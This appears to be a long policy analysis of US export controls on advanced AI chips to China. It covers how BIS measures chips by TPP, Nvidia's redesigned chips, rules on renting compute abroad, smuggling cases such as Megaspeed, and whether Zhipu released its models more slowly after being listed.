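In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, former under secretary of commerce for export administration William Reinsch writes that excessive controls deprive technology companies of revenue they need to develop their next products. They also lead foreign buyers to turn to other suppliers or encourage other countries to create them. Reinsch says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, among other technologies. He describes China as both the best customer of American technology companies and the biggest threat to them. He does not think unrestricted sales are the answer, because American products would inevitably reach China and Russia.

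Nvidia has lost sales. It wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory after Washington demanded licenses for its China chips in April 2025 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). But this would weaken American technology only if Nvidia were short of research money, and its accounts suggest it isn't. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for its second fiscal quarter, up 106 percent in a year, and returned about $26 billion to shareholders. In the next quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, equal to about 2.5 percent of second-quarter revenue. As long as other customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, any chips China doesn't get go to them.

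The argument is stronger for smaller suppliers that depend on China, and it would be stronger for Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell. It is also stronger against the November 2026 rule than against the ban on direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects that rule to cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That equals 11 to 16 percent of a year's total revenue at the second-quarter rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, says orders for newer chips will protect overall revenue.

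Lost trust is harder to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide. They call it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead, arguing that a foreign business that loses access to an American model overnight learns not to rely on American AI. They also call it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China won't. China already requires a security assessment before a public launch.

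Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released a downloadable model the day after the order and advertised it as free from borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order could have affected only its marketing and perhaps its release date. Stronger evidence would be foreign customers of American models switching after June and citing reliability as their reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen, but the builders may have chosen Qwen because it is cheap and easy to modify.

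Sacks worried about trust in American chips outside China. According to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), in May 2025 he criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world, for restricting the spread of American technology. He warned that if Washington was too strict with other countries, it might one day find Huawei everywhere. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified another possible side effect. The rule covered the weights of advanced models trained on controlled American hardware but exempted published weights, which gave countries facing limits a reason to favor open models.

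The Trump administration scrapped that rule, but its November 2026 license requirement for chips going to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia poses a similar problem. Extending the controls to more third countries closes loopholes but gives more foreign customers a reason to look for another supplier.

### Scarcity and efficient methods

Huang told Patel that Chinese researchers "come up with extremely smart algorithms" because they are short of compute. He estimated that chips improve by about 25 percent a year, while better algorithms can multiply performance tenfold. He gave the example of the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, so a large model takes less computation to run. A developer with few chips can't put off such improvements the way one with plenty can.

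If Chinese chips had quickly replaced the missing American ones, there would have been little scarcity to force developers to be more efficient. The claims about domestic substitutes and efficiency can both hold only if the shortage lasted a few years before substitutes ended it, or if the substitutes were only partial.

Scarcity also helps a rival only if it leads to large efficiency gains. A developer that loses half its chips must double its efficiency to offset the loss, on top of any improvements it would have made anyway. If it loses nine-tenths of them, it needs a tenfold gain. Even then, it doesn't gain on better-supplied competitors if they copy its methods, as Amodei argued about DeepSeek.

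Efficiency research also takes compute. If scarcity spurs efficiency, developers with few chips should find more efficiency improvements than equally talented developers with many. Counting cheap Chinese models doesn't test this, because a developer can also make a cheap model by distilling an expensive one. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling an Anthropic model and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand, as Stout recounts. If that is true, K3's success owes less to efficiency than it seems to, and Moonshot was less short of chips than it seemed.

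A shortage may affect how developers release models as well as how they build them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, attributes China's preference for publishing weights partly to the controls. If he is right and published models spread Chinese influence, the controls would have an unwelcome result for Washington even if scarcity did not make Chinese engineers more inventive.

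### The Chinese government's position

Beijing's main official objection is that the restrictions are illegitimate. After BIS issued the rule on rented compute, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security and abused export controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo called the measures economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control dealings between China and other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions undermined market rules and the international trading order. China has the means to retaliate, since it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

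Unfair measures can still work, and Guo also accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, which suggests that Beijing expects the controls to do some harm. The argument that the controls are ineffective comes more often from Chinese academics. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu of Huaqiao University says that controls and Entity List entries have done little to slow Chinese technology and tend to speed up domestic innovation.

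The US government says its concern is military, and its exemption for recommender systems is consistent with that. Its other actions give Beijing's complaint some support. Fortune (2025) reported that the government sought a 15 percent share of Nvidia's H20 revenue, which would not reduce any military risk from the sales. The government also reportedly delayed Entity List entries for DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. This looks more like bargaining than a fixed security judgment. But China restricts imports of American chips to help its own chipmakers, so it doesn't consistently defend open markets either.

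### Commercial interests

Nvidia profits from looser rules, and Huang lobbied for months before Washington eased its H200 policy in January 2026. Nvidia's American customers have an interest in tighter rules, since chips that don't go to China may go to them. Huang accused people who support controls of sacrificing one part of the AI industry to benefit another.

These interests may also affect who speaks up. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls it surprising that more AI companies have not publicly backed limits on chip sales, and suggests that some may fear Nvidia would sell them fewer chips if they did. Huang denies that Nvidia would retaliate. Chinese chipmakers gain customers when either Washington or Beijing blocks American chips, so Huawei might lose if Washington lifted its export restrictions, as Beijing officially demands.

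### The questions that divide the two views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions:

- How much compute have Chinese developers lost? Supporters of controls think the loss is large enough to hold back research, while critics think that local chips, smuggling and renting have made up much of it.
- Did restricted developers release their models later? Supporters expect a delay in models that match American ones, even if smaller models keep coming. Critics expect developers to find ways around a shortage.
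- How soon did substitutes arrive? Controls can still serve their purpose if good substitutes take many years, but not if they take two or three.
- Has the gap between American and Chinese models grown? Critics say it has narrowed under the controls, and supporters reply that it would have narrowed faster without them.
- Do published weights undo the restriction? Anyone can download such a model, but running it for many users still takes chips.
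- What does it cost a country to restrict its own developers? Critics expect foreign customers to leave for good, whereas supporters think a short interruption is a fair price for keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands.

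## How much computing power the chip rules have taken away

The amount of compute that the chip rules have taken away has varied over time. Since October 2022 the US government has changed which chips are restricted several times, and Nvidia has designed new chips to fall just within the limits. The Chinese government has rejected some of the chips that the US allowed, and Chinese developers have rented or smuggled others. The loss is the difference between the compute these developers have and what they would have had without the rules. Nobody publishes either figure, so both have to be estimated.

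### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. It takes the number of operations a chip can carry out per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers involved, meaning how many binary digits store each number:

TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bit length

"Dense" means that the chip performs every operation. Chipmakers often advertise a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but that speed doesn't count toward TPP. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of those lengths gives.

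Nvidia's H100, the chip that most leading developers wanted in 2023, performs about 989 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP there is the same. The November 2026 rule on rented compute has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to roughly 760 H100s.

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 chips are enough. For Rubin, the generation it is now rolling out, Nvidia gives a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is a TPP of 140,000, so 86 chips are enough. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so two racks would exceed the threshold.

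TPP leaves out how fast a chip reads from its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Chips that serve users spend much of their time fetching a model's weights from memory, and the thousands of chips in a training run must constantly share results. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore perform very differently, and Nvidia made use of this when it designed chips for China.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

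In October 2022 BIS required a license for chips that scored at least 4,800 on what is now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

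The slower links made large training runs less efficient, but the processors kept their full TPP. So for about a year, the rules took little raw computing power away from Chinese companies that could pay for the modified chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the 2022 rule's condition about links and required a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the license requirements for the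 whole of China stayed in place, and BIS expected to update the rules at least once a year.

Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for further restrictions. Its performance density of about 2.9 was also below the limit of 3.2 for a chip of its class. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100.

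This was the first large cut in the computing power that Chinese companies could buy legally, and it affected training models much more than running them. The H20 reads from memory at 4 terabytes per second, somewhat faster than the H100, so it runs finished models well. It also sold well. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s in 2024, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, equal to that of 150,000 H100s.

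Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the next. One of them, in December 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips Chinese factories can make.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant licenses, and in August it asked for a share of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, they told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. So for much of the period after July 2025, Beijing was doing more than Washington to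 keep these chips out of China.

A larger change followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of about 15,800, almost seven times that of the H20.

The rule implementing this took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS (2026) moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, fall within these limits, but the B200 and anything newer do not.

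A seller also has to meet several conditions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia can therefore send China at most one H200 for every two that go to American users. The seller must certify that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and that neither the buyer nor anyone with remote access to the chips is a prohibited user, such as a military organization or a company on the Entity List. The chips must also be tested in an American laboratory, and they incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. According to Technopolis News, routing the chips through the United States allowed the government to collect its share of the sales.

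Few of the chips reached Chinese developers. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China. That was about 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue, which was $107.6 billion according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia has stopped these shipments and left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

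The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval in November have a combined TPP of 9.5 billion, four times that of the million H20s of 2024. Washington had approved their sale, so blaming the whole shortage on American rules would overstate the effect of those rules.

| Chip | TPP | How it stood under the rules | Sales to China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | Restricted from 2022 | License needed; an old chip |
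| A800 | About 5,000 | Fitted the 2022 limits; restricted from 2023 | License needed; an old chip |
| H100 | About 15,800 | Restricted from 2022 | License needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Fitted the 2022 limits; restricted from 2023 | License needed |
| H20 | About 2,370 | Fitted the 2023 limits; stopped in April 2025 and allowed again from July | License needed; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review | License needed; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
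| B200 | About 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limit | Presumption of denial |

### Renting abroad before November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its subsidiary in Malaysia. But they needed no license to sell the same chips to a Malaysian data center that then rented them to the Chinese company.

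In January 2025 BIS moved part of its restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad into the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Suppliers then asked whether the restriction had lapsed as well. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not, but that genuine data-center operators could continue to use the chips they already had "until further notice". Some suppliers may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries in the intervening year, thinking this was legal.

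Renting has been a much larger gap. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B200, for use by a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold that BIS adopted a year later. INF Tech was small compared with Alibaba and ByteDance, which reportedly trained their main models in Southeast Asia.

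### The November 2026 rule

BIS published the remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, an arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called unprecedented for a BIS rule. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

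The license requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another country that the rule covers. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement still applies to advanced chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that an American cloud company buys and keeps in the United States.

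A Chinese developer could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which dates from December 2024, in a single foreign data center without anyone needing a license. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. On 750 chips of the same speed, just under the threshold, it would take about five months. Training one of today's leading models on that many chips would take far too long.

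#### Linked data centers

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several buildings, so BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in each of two data centers in Malaysia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is well below the threshold on its own, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the suppliers need a license.

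Renting from several unconnected sites would still suit a company that runs many small experiments or serves customers in different countries, but not one doing a large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS's preamble also leaves some doubt about how to count customers, because it refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A data center that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would be under the threshold if BIS counts the firms separately, but over it if BIS combines them. Suppliers have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule.

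#### Existing services and license review

Some data centers were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS uses this threat because a data center that already has its chips may never need to export or transfer them again, but it needs to buy new ones every few years to stay competitive, and BIS can block those purchases.

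The deadline is tight because operators must have the license by then, and BIS can take 90 days or more to decide on an application. Even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

The rule's effect on compute is hard to predict because BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. If the agencies approve most applications, Chinese developers will keep their rented chips and BIS will mainly gain information about who uses them. If they refuse most, the rule could take away more compute than any other rule since 2023.

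#### The recommender exemption

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next, are exempt from the license requirement. The exemption could protect a substantial part of the overseas computing used by a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models. But the same chips can usually train language models too, so a data center would have to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was. According to Morrison Foerster, it is also unclear how the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline.

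#### The five added countries

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however few chips a customer orders. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, which gives customers there a reason to rent from American companies.

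The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the export of model weights.

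### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Smugglers do not report their sales, so any total is a guess based on incomplete evidence. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote for CNAS in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were probably smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they inferred it from reported smuggling cases and other indirect evidence.

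If most of those chips were comparable to the H100, 140,000 of them would have a total TPP of about 2.2 billion, close to the 2.4 billion total for the million H20s that Nvidia was expected to sell legally that year. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have added only about 7 percent to the H20s' total TPP.

Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, uses procurement records to report that universities under American restrictions obtained Nvidia's chips. Such records prove that chips reached particular buyers, but they leave out secret purchases, and a university usually needs far fewer chips than a leading developer.

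The largest known case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself, which would have been illegal at any point. According to the government's account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents then inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry.

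Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes Megaspeed as a major buyer of Nvidia's chips whose unusual global footprint has raised questions about whether it is a front for the Chinese government.

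The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a clash with China. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports divisions within the administration over the case. *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* (Holt, 2026) reports that in December the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed with redirecting Nvidia chips to China.

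The Information estimates that the two Huangs' relationship led to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. Some of these chips may never have entered China, since Megaspeed rented out chips in other countries. If so, renting them was legal at the time, and counting them as smuggled would be a mistake.

To compare the routes, the table below converts the reported values into numbers of chips at an assumed price of $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server's cost. Actual prices vary, and newer chips provide more TPP per dollar.

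| Route | Reported value | Chips at $35,000 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales to China, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 70,000 | Nvidia's accounts |
| Alleged diversion by the Supermicro defendants | $2.5 billion | 70,000 | US prosecutors' charges |
| Sales linked to Megaspeed | Over $7 billion | Over 200,000 | Press investigation; may include chips outside China |
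| Sales that Nvidia may lose next year under the November rule | $44–62 billion | 1.3–1.8 million | Forecast by the investment bank Jefferies |

The figures cover different periods and may overlap, so they cannot be added. The last figure is so much larger than the others that overseas data centers are probably the most important way around the chip rules. But that figure is the least certain, because it is a forecast of sales and some of the lost customers would be local companies in the five added countries.

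### American and Chinese totals

Estimates of national compute differ partly because they count different things. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75 percent of these systems' combined performance and China about 15 percent. The researchers estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners of restricted chips have good reason not to announce them. They also counted each system under the country where it is located, so a cluster that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

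Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China in 2026, although one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Both ratios can be right if the United States divides its larger total among more big developers and other users. The smaller ratio matters more for a developer's release pace.

Other figures in the debate measure production. The tenfold American advantage Patel cited is in the output of new computing power, and the 4 percent figure Anthropic used compares Huawei's planned output with Nvidia's. These estimates are a poor guide to what Chinese developers can use today because they leave out imported, smuggled and rented chips. They would matter more if BIS closed those routes.

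None of these estimates show how much of the difference the rules caused. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough comparison with the time before the 2023 restrictions. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other affected countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. Three years later China provided 2.2 percent, a share about nine-tenths smaller.

In dollars, direct sales to China have changed much less. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $14.5 billion in the quarter to October 2023, and China's 20 to 25 percent share was roughly $3 billion, compared with $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Over the same three years, Nvidia's sales to everyone else grew about ninefold. Chinese buyers' main loss has therefore been missing out on this growth. If they had kept a 20 percent share of Nvidia's sales, they would have spent about $21.5 billion in the latest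 quarter and received around 550,000 more chips, at the same assumed price.

This overstates the effect of the American rules, because Beijing blocked some of the sales and Chinese companies rented chips that Nvidia recorded as sales to other countries. Jefferies' forecast of a $44 billion to $62 billion loss can be used to estimate the rentals. That is 10 to 14 percent of a year's data-center revenue at the latest quarterly rate. If all of it were capacity for Chinese customers, they would be using about 12 to 17 percent of Nvidia's output, counting both purchases and rentals. Their earlier share was 20 to 25 percent, so they would have lost between a sixth and a half of it.

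The true loss was probably greater, since some of the revenue at risk comes from other customers and the forecast is for a year in which Nvidia expects to sell more. Still, the range between a sixth and nine-tenths shows how much the loss depends on rented chips. Chinese developers' loss will move toward the upper end if BIS refuses most of the licenses that overseas data centers must obtain by February 17, 2027.

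## Whether restricted developers released their models later

Release dates are public, so a delay should be easier to find than lost compute. Chinese developers on the Entity List are the obvious group to examine, because each listing has an exact date and unlisted rivals offer a comparison.

### The developers on the list

In October 2019 BIS listed SenseTime and Megvii, which made facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which specialized in speech. It accused them of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. All three were among the best-known AI companies in China, but none yet had a chatbot whose release the listing could delay.

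Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, came next, in January 2025. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* reports that BIS added 25 Chinese organizations at the time, ten of which belonged to Zhipu. BIS said they were helping to modernize China's military through AI research. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list. Its entry is strict, with both a presumption of denial for license applications and the foreign direct product rule.

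In March 2025 BIS added more than 50 Chinese organizations to the Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six units of the server and cloud company Inspur. Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the academy called its listing a mistake and demanded that Washington revoke it. The nonprofit has published around 200 models, which have been downloaded nearly 600 million times. It is a poor test of release pace because a research institute that publishes so many models of different kinds has no regular schedule to fall behind. Inspur supplies servers to other Chinese companies, so restrictions on it could also slow developers that are not on the list.

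Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List the year before. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, but the Commerce Department held the entries back to avoid a clash with Beijing. 齐 (2026), in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, adds that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, which a researcher at the think tank CSIS called the longest pause in more than a decade.

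BIS has since added more companies to the Entity List, but not DeepSeek. In November 2026 it added the chip-rental company Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the six, Apex, is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which is not itself on the list. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

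### SenseTime and iFlytek after 2019

Several Chinese companies presented chatbots to compete with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and their timing gives a rough test of whether the 2019 entity listings had slowed the listed companies. Baidu, which was not listed, presented its chatbot on March 16. SenseTime, which had been listed for three and a half years, presented one on April 10, a day before Alibaba, and iFlytek followed on May 6. The Chinese government then required companies to get approval before opening their chatbots to the public. SenseTime opened its service on August 31, the same day as Baidu and about two weeks before Alibaba, so it reached the public no later than these unlisted rivals. Its model may still have been worse than it would have been without the listing.

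The 2019 entity listings were also easy to get around. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that BIS had named only its Beijing subsidiary, that the rest of the group was legally distinct, and that the listing had not materially affected its business. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that SenseTime had bought restricted parts through intermediaries and that iFlytek had rented Nvidia A100 chips.

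BIS tightened the entries in October 2022 by applying the foreign direct product rule to all three companies. iFlytek moved its training to Huawei chips, and its executives have estimated the resulting delay at a few months. This is one of the few such estimates from a listed developer. iFlytek has some reason to make the switch sound quick, because it sells to Chinese schools and government bodies and advertises that it trains on Chinese hardware. The estimate also can't isolate the effect of the listing, since the country-wide chip rules appeared in the same month and would have pushed iFlytek toward Huawei anyway.

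Megvii may have suffered more through its finances. It applied to sell shares in Hong Kong six weeks before BIS listed it, and the application lapsed in early 2020. It never became a leading developer of language models. It is impossible to say whether more money would have changed that, because Megvii's main business was cameras and sensors, and many companies in that business missed the move to language models.

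### Zhipu's release dates

Zhipu is the best available case because it was releasing large language models before BIS listed it and has released many since. The table below covers its main general-purpose language models and leaves out lightweight, vision and single-purpose ones. The dates from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 come from Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*. Volcengine's *BigModel平台正式上线Plus系列全家桶* gives the date of GLM-4-Plus, which Zhipu presented at a conference.

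| Model | Release | Days since the previous main model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | January 16, 2024 | – |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 28, 2024 | 225 |
| (Entity List entry) | January 16, 2025 | – |
| GLM-4.5 | July 28, 2025 | 334 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 30, 2025 | 64 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 22, 2025 | 83 |
| GLM-5 | February 12, 2026 | 52 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 70 |
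| GLM-5.3 | August 18, 2026 | 63 |
| GLM-5.4 | November 23, 2026 | 97 |

The table has only one complete interval between Zhipu's main model releases before the listing, and it lasted 225 days. The seven intervals entirely after the listing average 69 days. Counting from the first ChatGLM model in March 2023 lowers the earlier average to about 133 days, still nearly twice the later one.

Some of the dates are debatable. 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* dates GLM-5.3 to August 14, four days before Z.ai does, and says that developers could connect their own software to it from August 19. Whether GLM-5.4 counts as a release is less clear. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Zhipu made it available to subscribers of its coding service, but 吕 (2026) notes in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that there had been no formal release. Leaving GLM-5.4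 out would lower the average to 64 days, so the choice makes little difference.

#### The gap in early 2025

The 334-day gap between GLM-4-Plus and Zhipu's next main model, GLM-4.5, is the only sign of a delay in the table. BIS listed Zhipu 141 days into that gap, 193 days before GLM-4.5's release.

If Zhipu had kept to its earlier interval of 225 days, it would have released a successor to GLM-4-Plus around April 10, 2025. It released new models, including versions for reasoning, on April 14, according to *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025). But these had only 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 355 billion for GLM-4.5. Supporters of export controls would expect this pattern and would consider the large model about three and a half months late.

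That estimate is weak because it relies on a single earlier interval, and there is another explanation. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four days after Zhipu's listing took effect. R1 showed that an openly published model could reason through problems step by step, which led developers in China and elsewhere to change their plans. Zhipu may have spent the spring rebuilding its models around reasoning. It had probably also arranged much of its compute for the first half of 2025 before BIS acted.

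#### Updates and new base models

A developer can release models often without frequent large training runs by training an existing base model further, on coding or other tasks, and giving the result a new version number. According to 钛媒体, Zhipu made GLM-5.3 this way, using the same base as GLM-5.2.

Zhipu has increased the size of its models much less often than it has released numbered versions. It took 199 days to go from GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, to GLM-5, with 744 billion. The next increase is due with GLM-5.5, which will have about 3 trillion parameters and which Zhipu's management expects to release in December 2026, according to 吕. By December 5, 296 days had passed since GLM-5, so the intervals between increases in size have grown while those between numbered releases have shrunk. GLM-5.4 may still be a larger step than an ordinary update, because it reportedly uses a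 new architecture.

GLM-5.5 may also be late. 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026) describes notes that circulated online in October, supposedly from a conversation with a Zhipu expert, and gave a release date of late October or early November. If the notes were genuine, the model is at least a month late. They mentioned training problems that Zhipu had recently solved but did not attribute them to a lack of chips. GLM-5.5 is four times as large as its predecessor, and an increase of that size can cause training problems on any hardware.

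The published details of GLM-5 also allow a rough calculation of how much compute Zhipu used. Training takes about six operations for every active parameter and every token, or piece of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

GLM-5 has a mixture-of-experts design, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-4.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, while GLM-5 has 40 billion and was trained on 28.5 trillion. By these figures, initial training took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-4.5 and 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5. Compute grew by only about 55 percent, although the total number of parameters more than doubled.

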